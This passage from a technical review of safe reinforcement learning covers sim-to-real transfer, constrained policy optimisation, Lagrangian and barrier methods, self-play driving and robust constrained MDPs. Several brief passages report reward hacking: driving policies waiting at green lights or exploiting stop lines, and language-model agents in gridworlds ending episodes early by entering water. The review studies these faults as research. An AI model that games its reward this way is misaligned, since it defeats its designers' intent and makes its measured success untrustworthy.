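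The size of the penalty may have contributed, though Kenton and colleagues did not vary it. With these rewards, taking a 60% chance of reaching the goal and a 40% chance of falling into lava earns 0.2 points on average, more than waiting for time to run out. The rewards therefore favor risking the lava when the agent is unsure about a new map, even though the experimenters counted a fall as unacceptable and a timeout as harmless.

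CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin, was a harder test. Combining five agents did not significantly reduce falls on new levels. Kenton and colleagues suspect the delay between mistake and accident, since an agent that jumps badly cannot change course in the air and lands in the lava a few steps later. The reward was also less helpful than in the grid because the agent lost the same 5 points for running out of time as for touching lava. When the five agents had trained on only ten levels, disagreement among them helped predict a fall one step ahead. It helped less ten steps ahead, when there might still have been time to avoid the jump.

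### New obstacles

*Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Knight and Achiam, 2020) used a constraint instead of a penalty. A simulated robot had to travel down a cluttered hallway using a camera. It earned reward for moving forward and incurred a cost for touching an obstacle. A Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts, held the average cost to 0.01 per step, or 10 over a full 1,000-step episode. In training the obstacles were walls. The experimenters then replaced them with poles or moving human figures. They tested two robot bodies, Point, which controls its heading and speed directly, and Doggo, which has four legs and must learn to walk.

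| Robot and new obstacles | Return, trained there | Cost, trained there | Return, transferred | Cost, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1,090 | 0.4 | 756 | 1,000 |
| Point, human figures | 1,040 | 16 | 935 | 5.5 |
| Doggo, poles | 800 | 1.8 | 877 | 3.1 |
| Doggo, human figures | 965 | 2.2 | 946 | 3.9 |

Three of the four transferred policies stayed within the limit without further training, but the fourth exceeded it a hundredfold. Knight and Achiam warn that a robot that has only seen walls can get stuck between poles. The same change barely affected Doggo, so a description of the change would not have predicted the result. Return would also have been a poor indicator of safety, since Point kept 69% of the return of a policy trained among poles while its cost was 2,500 times as high. Costs among human figures were low partly because only the robot's first contact with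 each figure counted.

When the robots continued to learn in the new hallway, they accumulated much less total cost than robots that started there from scratch. They relied on an extra input, the reward and cost from the previous step, to learn to step back after touching something. Without this input, a robot could lean against a wall and keep incurring cost.

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train a *safety critic*, separate from the policy, and transfer it to the new task. The robot first practises where failure is tolerable, and the critic learns to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure later. In the new task, the robot chooses only among actions whose estimated risk is below a threshold. Across navigation, four-legged walking and handling an object with a five-fingered hand, they report substantially fewer falls and drops than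 with standard methods. However, because the critic learned under the first environment's dynamics, it can underestimate risks that are higher in the new one.

### Altered physics

The sim-to-real gap is mainly a change in physics, which none of these map and obstacle tests reproduced. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested such changes in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, using a benchmark called the Real-World RL suite. They trained policies for four simulated bodies (a cart that balances a pole, a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid), then changed one physical parameter at a time, such as the length of the pole, the damping of the joints or the friction of the ground. In many cases the policy failed completely. The experiment measured return, so it shows that the bodies stopped performing their task but not how often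 they violated safety constraints.

Training in the altered world did not solve everything either. In a second experiment the agents learned from the start with small variations in a physical parameter, action and observation delays of three steps, noise, occasional sensor faults and several other complications. One of the two algorithms scored as follows:

| Task | Ordinary simulator | All complications at their mildest |
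|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 860 | 482 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 |
| Quadruped | 999 | 788 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 |

Each complication alone had left the algorithms close to their best performance. Domain randomization can run into the same difficulty, because adding every plausible error to the simulator may make the task impossible for the algorithm to learn.

The suite also includes safety limits, for instance on joint angles and the force on the feet, and a reward that mixes them with the task:

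$$r = (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,r_{\text{safe}},$$

where r_safe is the number of limits the robot respects at that step and α is a weight between 0 and 1. As α rises, violations fall quickly, but too high a value soon spoils the task, as with any safety penalty. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured it only in unaltered simulators, so they did not find out which values of α still keep a robot within its limits when the friction changes.

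### Driving with simple rewards

Simulated driving provides the best counter-evidence, since simple rewards combined with a great deal of varied experience have produced capable policies there. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a policy in CARLA, a simulator of whole towns, with this reward:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T.$$

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step t. Each factor p_t is 1 unless the car breaks a minor rule, such as the speed limit. The factor then drops below 1 and reduces the points for that step. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode and subtracts T = 1.

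The 1-point penalty for a crash is small compared with the reward lost for the rest of the route. Ignoring discounting, the car loses 71 points if it crashes after 30% of the route, but only 6 if it crashes after 95%. The loss therefore shrinks as the car nears its destination, even though a crash there does no less damage. But a route is worth at most 100 points, so the car cannot collect reward indefinitely by doing something other than driving.

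An earlier method called Roach shows why this helps. Its reward adds separate terms for speed, position and direction. Some of its policies learned to wait at green lights until they turned red, because standing still at a red light earned the full speed reward. Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards using CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. With 256 samples per training update, policies trained with Roach's reward scored 34 and those trained with the simple reward scored 21. With 1,024 samples, the scores were 2 and 38. Larger updates make it practical to train on many computers at once, and after 300 million samples the simple reward led to a score of 64. Roach itself had scored 22, and a rule-based planner with inside information about the coming hazards scored 73.

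The same method also did well in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. On the standard Val14 test, it scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other cars replayed their recordings and 90.6 when they reacted. But Jaeger and colleagues retrained the policy for nuPlan with 500 million samples, so the results show that the training method transferred. They provide little evidence of how a policy would perform in a new environment without retraining.

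Val14 is also an easy test. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions scores 92 on Val14. Most of the traffic in such tests follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that keeps each car in its lane at a safe distance from the one ahead.

The 2025 paper "Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play" comes closer to a test of transfer. Its simulator, Gigaflow, uses *self-play*, in which copies of the policy drive all the cars. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Gigaflow also drew the reward weights at random and gave them to the policy as an input, so the cars learned many driving styles and encountered those styles in other cars. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that all the training maps were synthetic and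 that all the cars had the same dynamics. Even so, the policy did well enough on the CARLA and Waymax benchmarks that later papers compare their results with it, and Distelzweig and colleagues call the approach "highly effective". This is evidence that a policy can handle roads unlike those it trained on if its experience is broad enough.

### Is it the amount of experience or its variety?

Distelzweig and colleagues trained their own self-play policies for 100 billion steps, without random reward weights. They used a simple reward, which covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and a more complex one, which added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. With the simple reward, the policy almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM cars, and further training did not steadily reduce that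 rate. The gap was even larger with the complex reward.

On 1,000 difficult traffic scenes, the simple-reward policy's overall score was 59.5 among copies of itself, 46.7 among IDM cars and 38.8 among recorded human drivers, who do not react to it. The drop from first to last was 35%. But the score of the rule-based planner, which had no training partners, also fell, from 29.1 to 20.6 (29%). Much of the policy's decline in score therefore comes from harder traffic, and the tenfold rise in collisions is better evidence that it had come to depend on its training partners.

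More maps, by contrast, helped a great deal. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often self-play policies caused collisions among IDM cars, depending on the number of training maps:

| Training maps | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% |
| 100 | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% |

The rate fell by a factor of 13 as the number of maps rose from 10 to 10,000, and then stopped falling. Human driving data also helped when maps were scarce. With 100 maps, half an hour of it cut the rate to 16.8%, but three hours cut it only to 21.8%.

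*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the team hopes to deploy them. The policies crossed intersections without collisions in specially built scenarios, but they performed worse than Gigaflow on the CARLA and Waymax benchmarks. The likely reasons included ignoring stop signs, exploiting the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relying too much on other cars to give way. This last fault is a natural result of self-play, because a policy that trains among cooperative copies of itself gains little reward from learning to handle drivers who don't yield.

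Self-play may not be essential, however. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a policy on one car in mixed traffic with having the same policy also control up to ten other cars. The second method showed no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates.

A more cautious policy does not always have fewer collisions. Distelzweig and colleagues trained another policy with adjustable reward weights and compared three settings among IDM cars. The aggressive setting caused the most collisions, but the cautious one caused slightly more than the normal one. They attribute the cautious setting's extra collisions to hesitation in dense traffic, which can create dangerous situations.

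### How far these tests are from real roads

Most of these driving policies receive the positions of nearby cars and the layout of the road directly from the simulator, while a real car has to infer them from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses this by training policies that drive from images. It reports that their driving skill carries over to real-world observations after a light adjustment of the perception system, but a benchmark of real observations does not measure performance in traffic. The tests by Distelzweig and colleagues also leave out traffic lights and stop signs, which were among the weak points of the Tartu policies.

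*SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main challenges for deploying self-play policies, because a policy that maximises its reward may drive in ways that people cannot anticipate.

The test distances are also far too short to establish a low crash rate. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human figures of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and, by a stricter measure, up to one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. The CARLA test that Jaeger and colleagues used has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, at most 72 kilometres in all. Even a policy that completed every route without a crash could still, at the 95% confidence level, crash as often as once every 24 kilometres. That rate is about a thousand times the San Francisco figure, though the comparison is not exact because the routes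 contain far more hazards per kilometre than ordinary driving.

Tests on hardware avoid the problem of replacing one simulator with another. As and colleagues ran such tests, measuring safety costs directly on a race car and a quadruped. None of the driving studies above includes an equivalent test.

### Telling the causes apart

The best-supported explanation for these failures is that agents train in too few environments. In Kenton and colleagues' grids, only the maps changed, while the physics and the penalty stayed the same, yet agents that had mastered their training maps still fell into lava. The driving results with 10 to 50,000 maps also support this explanation and measure the improvement from adding maps. However, collisions levelled off at 3 to 4%, so greater variety alone did not eliminate them.

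These tests make it harder to isolate errors in the simulator, because the designers know exactly what they changed. The Real-World RL suite shows that a change in physics alone can make a policy fail on a task it had mastered. It can't show how large a real simulator's errors are, or whether they are the kinds of errors the suite tests.

The form of the penalty has had the least direct testing. Some reward faults appear before conditions change, as with the cars that waited at green lights. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports another in language models trained on the 2017 gridworlds. In a task where an agent must cross an island without entering the water, the smaller models learned to head for the water, because ending the episode early lost fewer points than wandering around. Training on more maps would not correct that incentive. In the lava world, by contrast, the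 same training raised validation scores from strongly negative to good.

None of these studies tested a fixed penalty and a constraint under the same change in conditions. Knight and Achiam showed that a constraint can fail badly after transfer, but they had no penalised agent for comparison. Distelzweig and colleagues compared two rewards, and both led to many more collisions in unfamiliar traffic. A fair experiment would train one agent with a penalty and another with a constraint until both had the same accident rate in the simulator, then count each agent's accidents under the same changed conditions. Otherwise, the agent that started further below the accident limit would probably look more robust, regardless of how it was trained.

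## Constraints kept separate from the reward

Most algorithms that train a policy under a constraint turn the constraint back into a penalty, but the algorithm, rather than the designer, sets the penalty's weight.

### Finding the weight during training

The best-known procedure is the *Lagrangian method*. It combines the return J(π), the expected total cost C(π) and the budget d into one expression,

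$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy while λ stays fixed. As Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out, reward and cost simply add up if both use the same discount factor. Any standard learning algorithm can therefore carry out this step by training on the reward r − λc. The second step measures the policy's cost and moves the multiplier up or down by the same rule as in the patrol task, λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is the step size.

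Suppose a robot that travels at v metres per second earns 10v points per trip and falls 5v² times per 100 trips. The limit is 5 falls per 100 trips. If each fall subtracts λ points, a trip scores 10v − 0.05λv² on average, which is highest at v = 100/λ. Training starts with λ = 50. Each update raises λ by 4 points for every fall per 100 trips above the limit, or lowers it by 4 points for every fall below.

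| Update | Points lost per fall (λ) | Best speed (m/s) | Falls per 100 trips | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 2.00 | 20.0 | +60.0 |
| 2 | 110.0 | 0.91 | 4.1 | −3.5 |
| 3 | 106.5 | 0.94 | 4.4 | −2.4 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 0.96 | 4.6 | −1.6 |

The multiplier settles at 100, where the robot travels at 1 metre per second and falls 5 times per 100 trips. This value measures how much the reward would rise if the limit on falls were slightly looser. With 6 falls allowed instead of 5, the robot could travel at 1.10 metres per second and earn 0.95 points more per trip, close to the 1 point calculated from the multiplier (100 points per fall times 0.01 more falls per trip). If the robot stayed within the limit even at full speed, the multiplier would drop to zero and the constraint would have no effect.

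The result is still a penalty, with a weight that the algorithm found in the simulator. Suppose the real floor is more slippery, and the robot falls twice as often at any given speed. With the copied policy, the robot still travels at 1 metre per second, but it falls 10 times per 100 trips, twice the budget. During training, the multiplier would have risen in response, but nothing updates it after zero-shot transfer. A designer could not have guessed the right weight from the simulated one either. Training on the real floor would have ended at 0.71 metres per second with a multiplier of 71, which is lower than in the simulator because each extra fall allows a smaller increase in speed there.

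In the table, the robot finds the best speed for each λ before λ changes again. A neural network learns more slowly, so the multiplier responds to the cost with a delay. According to Belouadah and colleagues, the policy is then unsafe while the multiplier is small and too cautious once it has grown large, and the cost swings above and below the budget. The step size also matters. If it had been five times as large in the example, the first update would have raised λ from 50 to 350 and slowed the robot to 0.29 metres per second. And in problems like the patrol task, no value of the multiplier makes the required policy the only optimal one.

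### Trust regions and barriers

*Constrained policy optimization*, or CPO, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep each new policy within the budget instead of correcting it afterwards. At each update it considers only policies close to the current one, a set called the trust region, and predicts their cost from data that the current policy has collected:

$$C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \approx C(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d.$$

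The *cost advantage* A_C(s, a) is the extra future cost, on average, of taking action a in state s instead of following the current policy. If the current policy's cost is 4, the budget is 5 and γ = 0.99, the average advantage of the new policy's actions may be at most 0.01. The formula multiplies this average by 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so an error of 0.01 in the estimate would use up the whole remaining margin of 1.

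CPO also needs second derivatives, which take time to compute. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, found that its computing time grows in proportion to the number of constraints. They chose an *interior-point* method for their walking robots, which maximises

$$J(\pi) + \frac1t \sum_k \log\big(d_k - C_k(\pi)\big),$$

with one logarithm for each constraint k. HOUND's reward applied a similar logarithm to individual joint speeds and angles, whereas this one applies to a policy's expected total cost. Differentiating shows that the barrier acts like a penalty with weight 1/(t(d − C)). With t = 100, the weight is 0.01 when the cost is 1 below its budget and 1 when it is 0.01 below. The method therefore increases the penalty as the margin shrinks, and it does so before the policy breaks the limit.

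An untrained robot exceeds its budget on almost every constraint, and the logarithm is undefined when that happens. Kim, Oh and colleagues handle this by temporarily loosening the budget. If the true budget is 2.5 and the current cost is 10, they set the limit at 10.05, which is the current cost plus 2% of the budget. Because the margin is so small, the barrier pushes the cost down, and the limit falls with the cost until the limit reaches 2.5.

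### Comparisons in simulated benchmarks

CPO has the stronger theory, but Belouadah and colleagues say that simpler methods using only first derivatives, including the Lagrangian ones, can match or beat it. They cite the 2019 study by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced Safety Gym.

Belouadah and colleagues ran their own comparison of twelve methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later benchmark. The limit on the average cost per episode was 25. On the four navigation tasks, the Lagrangian version of a standard learning algorithm called PPO compares with CPO as follows:

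| Task | Lagrangian: reward | Lagrangian: cost | CPO: reward | CPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 0.52 | 25.8 | 0.85 | 33.3 |
| Car, goal | 27.7 | 26.8 | 26.7 | 27.4 |
| Point, buttons | 9.1 | 24.1 | 7.0 | 25.0 |
| Point, goal | 21.8 | 22.0 | 22.6 | 26.9 |

The Lagrangian method had the lower cost each time, which fits the earlier finding, but it still exceeded the limit on two tasks. On two walking tasks, with a simulated ant and a simulated humanoid, CPO had the lower cost and slightly less reward. The ordinary interior-point method exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks despite its barrier.

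CSPO, the method that Belouadah and colleagues propose, addresses the multiplier's delay by adding a correction as soon as the cost exceeds the budget. The penalty weight becomes

$$\lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,C-d)}{\|\nabla C\|^2},$$

where ‖∇C‖ measures how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the policy network, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 2, α is 0.3 and the cost is 5 over budget. If ‖∇C‖² is 1, the weight rises at once to 3.5. If it is 10, so that even a small change to the network could overshoot, the weight rises only to 2.15. The correction disappears once the policy is within budget, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem.

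CSPO's average cost stayed under the limit on all nine tasks, and on the four navigation tasks it earned the most reward of the methods that met the limit. But on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, three other methods that met the limit earned about 40% more. Belouadah and colleagues used a different α for walking than for navigation, so α still needs some tuning.

A trained policy is also tied to the budget it learned under. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a Lagrangian method to train policies at budgets of 20, 40 and 60, then blended the actions of neighbouring policies to cover other budgets from 10 to 70. With a simulated drone that had to fly fast between two boundaries, the blended policies exceeded their budgets by 48 on average. Training at six budgets instead of three reduced this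 only to 30. Yao and colleagues' own method, which gives the policy the budget as an input, exceeded the budgets by 0.2. An engineer who discovers in a trial that an ordinary Lagrangian policy's budget was too loose would usually have to train it again.

All these benchmarks measure a policy's cost in the simulator where it trained, not on a real robot.

### What different limits allow

A limit on the average total cost is the easiest to train with, but it may not be what the designer needs. Suppose a robot's motors exceed their torque limit on the following numbers of time steps in ten episodes:

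0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 27.

Whether the robot is safe enough depends on the kind of limit.

| Limit | Result in these episodes | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5 overloads per episode on average | 4 | Yes |
| At most 10% of episodes with more than 5 overloads | 10% | Yes |
| At most 10 overloads on average in the worst 20% of episodes | 15.5 | No |
| No overloads at all | Overloads in 7 episodes | No |

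The third limit uses the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. It is the only one of the first three limits that detects the problem with the last episode. The mild episodes offset it in the average, and the probability limit counts it as one bad episode however bad it is. If that episode had 47 overloads instead of 27, the average would rise to 6 and break the average limit, but the probability limit would still be met. Three episodes with 6 overloads each and seven with none would meet the average and CVaR limits but break the probability limit. CVaR is also harder to estimate, since only the two worst episodes out of ten contribute to it here.

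Wachi and colleagues set out seven common formulations and show how some can stand in for others. For example, the probability that an episode contains any violation is never higher than the expected number of violations:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of violations}].$$

A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of any overload in an episode can therefore require an average of at most 0.05 overloads per episode, which the Lagrangian method can handle. This may be far stricter than necessary. For example, a policy that causes 27 overloads in one episode out of twenty and none in the others meets the 5% limit, but its average is 1.35 overloads per episode, 27 times the permitted value.

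A limit at every time step can apply to the expected cost or to the actual cost. The expected cost at a step is an average over episodes. If a motor with a limit of 18 newton-metres produces 10 at a certain step in half of all episodes and 22 in the other half, the average is 16 and the constraint is satisfied, although the motor is overloaded at that step in half of the episodes. A limit on the actual cost requires it to stay within the limit with probability one. Wachi and colleagues include a form in which the limit changes over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

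Even a constraint that holds with probability one is guaranteed only under the randomness in the model, so it does not cover a wet floor that the simulator never produces. To protect against that, the constraint must hold across a set of possible dynamics.

### Eleven limits on seven robots

Kim, Oh and colleagues tested whether constraints could replace most of a walking robot's reward. They kept the reward terms for following the commanded speed, low torque and smooth actions, and replaced the others with eleven constraints. Six constraints limit how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or a body part other than the feet touching the ground. Four limit an average physical quantity, such as the speed at which feet slide over the ground, and the last requires the left and right sides to move symmetrically.

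They trained policies in simulation for seven robots weighing 11 to 135 kilograms, six of them four-legged and the other the two-legged Atlas. Of the three reward weights, they retuned only the one for torque. They then ran the policies on two real robots without further training. One of these, Raibo, sprinted over grass at 2 metres per second and climbed slippery slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 metre per second.

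The team also recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo outdoors and checked three of the limits:

| Quantity | Permitted cost | Cost in simulation | Cost on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint speed | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

These are some of the most direct measurements of a simulated safety limit on a real robot. All three costs stayed well below the limit, although the torque cost was twice as high as in simulation. The comparison isn't exact, because the outdoor routes differed from the simulated terrain and the robot ran a second network. That network had learned to imitate the constrained policy using only the robot's own sensors, and had no constraints of its own.

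The cost is the share of joints outside their range, averaged over time. With twelve joints, a limit of 0.025 allows one joint to be out of range 30% of the time. The measured cost for joint angles, 0.007, is equivalent to one joint being out of range about 8% of the time. This may be harmless if the designer chose a range narrower than the hardware allows, but the constraint does not guarantee that every joint always stays within its range.

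The policies stayed below their limits with a margin because the logarithmic barrier penalizes a policy before it reaches a limit. Kim, Oh and colleagues compared it with P3O, a method that applies a penalty only once the policy exceeds the limit. In simulation, P3O's joint-angle cost ended exactly at the limit of 0.025, which left no margin for error on a real robot, while the barrier's ended at 0.015. The parameter t controls this margin. With t = 10 the cost fell to 0.004, but the robot followed its commanded speed less well. With t = 1,000 the cost was 0.023, and the policy exceeded a separate limit on unwanted body motion. Nothing in the method relates the size of the margin to the simulator's error.

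### Violations that end the episode

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, use neither a multiplier nor a barrier. When the robot breaks a limit, the training program treats the episode as if it might end there, so the robot may lose all the reward it would have earned afterwards. The simulation itself carries on. The probability of ending is

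$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\text{violation of limit } i}{\text{largest recent violation of limit } i}\Big),$$

where p_i is the highest probability the designer allows for limit i. Take a torque limit of 3 newton-metres, a largest recent violation of 4 and p = 0.25. A joint at 4 newton-metres is 1 over the limit, so δ = 0.25 × 1/4, or about 6%. If 10 points of reward lie ahead, the violation costs 0.6 points on average. Later in training, when the largest violation has shrunk to 1, the same overload leads to a probability of 25% and costs 2.5 points.

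The penalty is thus always a share of the future reward, so multiplying every reward by ten would not make violations more attractive, whereas it would with a fixed penalty. But when little reward remains, the penalty for breaking a limit is small, as it was for the simulated car close to its destination.

The team trained policies for Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, under more than 60 limits. For collisions and hard foot impacts, p was 1 throughout. For most other limits, it rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore first. On flat ground in simulation, averaged over four training runs, CaT earned a reward of 683 and broke the torque limit 0.5% of the time. N-P3O, a rival method, earned 593 and broke it 8% of the time, but the team used its own reproduction of that method. When any violation always ended the episode, the robot learned nothing and earned a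 reward of 0. Chane-Sane and colleagues think this happened because an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never receives any reward to learn from.

They then ran CaT policies on the real robot, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles:

| Version | Obstacles crossed | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT, speed as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| CaT, speed as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
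| Posture and gait limits on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The first version crossed fewer obstacles partly because it often wouldn't climb stairs sideways. It succeeded in 42.5% of those attempts, compared with 85% for the second version. The third version still applied limits meant for flat ground, such as keeping the body level, on terrain where the robot has to tilt, and it broke the torque limit most. Adding constraints therefore doesn't always make a robot safer, because meeting one limit can force it to break another.

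These results show that a policy trained in simulation can keep a real motor within its limit more than 99% of the time while the robot climbs. But N-P3O was not run on the real robot, so the large difference between the two methods was measured only in simulation. External cameras tracked the robot and supplied its map of the obstacles, which removed most of the perception errors it would face outside a laboratory.

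*Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (2023), by Lee, Schroth and colleagues in Marco Hutter's group, is a larger comparison of several constrained algorithms, meant to find one suitable for practical use. According to Chane-Sane and colleagues, Lee's team used a modified P3O on a wheeled four-legged robot and reported safer policies and easier reward tuning, though the algorithm was more complicated. A follow-up, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), evaluated five constrained algorithms.

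### Training without any reward

*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) removes the reward altogether. The robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from a random pose. The designers wrote only constraints, for instance that each leg must end within 0.001 radians and 1 millimetre of its target, that the body must not touch the floor, and that no hip joint may turn faster than 2 radians per second. The policy maximises the sum of these constraint terms, each multiplied by its own Lagrange multiplier. A multiplier grows if the robot keeps breaking the corresponding constraint and shrinks otherwise.

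In simulation, policies trained with five hand-written rewards all failed to reach the upright pose, while one trained with only the pose and falling constraints succeeded. Ishihara and colleagues claim only that a working reward is difficult to find, not that none exists. The learning algorithm also mattered, since PPO with Lagrange multipliers and CaT both failed on the same constraints. On the real robot, the policy with all the constraints stood up from all 19 poses tested.

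Adding the constraints one at a time showed the effect of each. The speed limit cut the fastest joint speed in simulation from 8.9 radians per second to 1.1. Requiring a level body then cut the final tilt from about 4 degrees to 0.06, while the fastest joint speed rose to 1.7, still within its limit. The body touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the constraint allowed no contact. When the constraints cannot all be met, the multipliers act as priorities and the result is a compromise, as with a weighted reward.

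The approach suits tasks that are finished once certain conditions hold. Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to apply to a task such as walking as fast as possible, which has no natural threshold.

### Readable limits and unmeasured costs

The best-supported advantage of constraints is that they take less work to set. Kim, Oh and colleagues show this with a simulated robot that had to move forward without bumping its body, sliding its feet or losing its trotting gait. With penalties, they needed nine rounds of training. A weight of 1 on body contact had little effect, 100 was still too low and 10,000 worked. For foot sliding, 10,000 reduced the reward for speed too much, so they went back to 1,000. With constraints, they needed three rounds, one for each problem, because they could specify the result they wanted directly, such as an average sliding speed of at most 0.1 metres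 per second. The engineers who carried out both procedures favoured constraints, so the exact ratio means little, but the reason for the difference is convincing.

The simulated policies also continued to meet every constraint when the team doubled the reward weight on torque or on smoothness.

Some limits carry over to other robots. Kim, Oh and colleagues applied a twelve-term reward tuned for Raibo to ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. The resulting policy followed its commanded speed poorly and held its legs at awkward angles, because the reward terms had different sizes on the heavier robot. The version with constraints transferred well without retuning. On Raibo, the policy trained with the twelve-term reward had tracked speed better, with an error of 0.36 compared with 0.50, but the difference almost vanished when both methods used the same formula for the speed reward. Limits on joint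 speed and torque came from each robot's specification file. Other limits depend on the robot's size, so the team had to choose new values for body height and foot clearance on smaller robots.

None of these advantages corrects the simulator, and a real foot may slide faster than the 0.1 metres per second that the constraint allowed in training. A separate cost helps an engineer notice such an error if the robot can measure the relevant quantity, because the engineer can then compute the cost from the robot's own data and compare it with its budget. Kim, Oh and colleagues could verify three of their eleven limits on Raibo: joint angle, speed and torque. For sliding feet and contact between the body and the ground, they had only the costs from the simulator.

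## Constraints that allow for errors in the simulator

Unlike the constrained methods described so far, robust methods try to tie the safety margin to the size of the simulator's error. Some require the limit to hold for a set of possible dynamics, and others discourage actions whose results the simulator cannot predict reliably. Several come with a proof of safety, but each proof depends on an assumption about how much reality can differ from the simulations.

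### A limit for every simulator in a set

A *robust constrained MDP* replaces the single simulator with a set U of possible dynamics, called the uncertainty set. The policy has to meet its budget under the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in U} J_P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in U} C_P(\pi) \le d.$$

In the earlier example with a dry and a wet corridor, this rules out the fast gait, which met its budget of 0.05 falls only on average. The careful gait falls 5% of the time on the wet floor, so it just meets the budget, no matter how many dry corridors the designer adds. If the real dynamics belong to U, the real cost is also within the budget.

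Finding such a policy is difficult. The Lagrangian method combines reward and cost into a single score, but a robust problem has a worst case for each, and As and colleagues note that the two can differ. Suppose a robot earns 4 points on thick carpet and never falls there, while on ice it earns 9 points and falls in 10% of episodes. Carpet is worse for reward and ice is worse for safety. With a penalty of 20 points per fall, the robot averages 9 − 2 = 7 points on ice and 4 on carpet. A program that searches for a single worst floor therefore picks carpet, and the robot never experiences a fall when it trains there.

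Treating the two worst cases separately creates another problem. The change that raises the worst-case reward may also raise the worst-case cost, so the two gradients can cancel at a policy that is not the best one. Kitamura and colleagues proved in 2024 that the Lagrangian approach can get stuck this way. Their alternative, the *epigraph form*, sets a target b for the worst-case return and solves

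$$\min_\pi \max\Big(b - \min_{P \in U} J_P(\pi),\;\; \max_{P \in U} C_P(\pi) - d\Big).$$

The first entry is the shortfall from the target and the second is the amount over budget. If the result is zero or less, some policy reaches the target safely under all the dynamics in U, and the program raises b. Otherwise it lowers b. Halving the interval ten times narrows the range for the best achievable return to about a thousandth of its starting width. Each training step works only on the larger entry, so the program never adds conflicting gradients.

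This algorithm has proofs of safety and near-optimality, but it must repeatedly find the worst dynamics in U, which is hard for a robot with dozens of continuous state variables. According to As and colleagues, such methods are difficult to scale and usually require engineers to change their training software substantially.

RAMU, by Queeney and Benosman, uses a *coherent risk measure*, such as the CVaR, to give bad outcomes more weight instead of searching for a single worst case. If four plausible models predict future costs of 1, 1, 2 and 6, the average cost is 2.5, while the average of the worse half is 4. RAMU applies the risk measure to its estimates of future reward and cost, but collects its data in one standard simulator. In tests by As and colleagues, it did about as well as their own method on tasks from the Real-World RL suite, but much worse on a simulated race car whose training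 model lacked tyre forces.

*Optimal-transport perturbations*, which Queeney and colleagues proposed in 2023, change the recorded data instead. Before updating its estimates, the program takes the state that followed an action and moves it a limited distance towards a worse outcome. If a foot landed 2 centimetres from the edge of a stair and the allowed shift is 1 centimetre, the program learns as if the foot had landed 1 centimetre from the edge. The simulator needs no changes because the shifts are applied only in the learning update. On simulated control tasks, this made policies considerably safer under altered conditions than standard constrained training did. The designer still has to choose the allowed distance without knowing how large the simulator's error is.

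### Charging for disagreement between simulators

SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues, keeps ordinary domain randomization and changes only the cost. Their bound on the real cost, described earlier, depends on the distance between simulated and real next states. Nobody can measure that distance without the real robot, so SPiDR uses the disagreement among several simulators instead.
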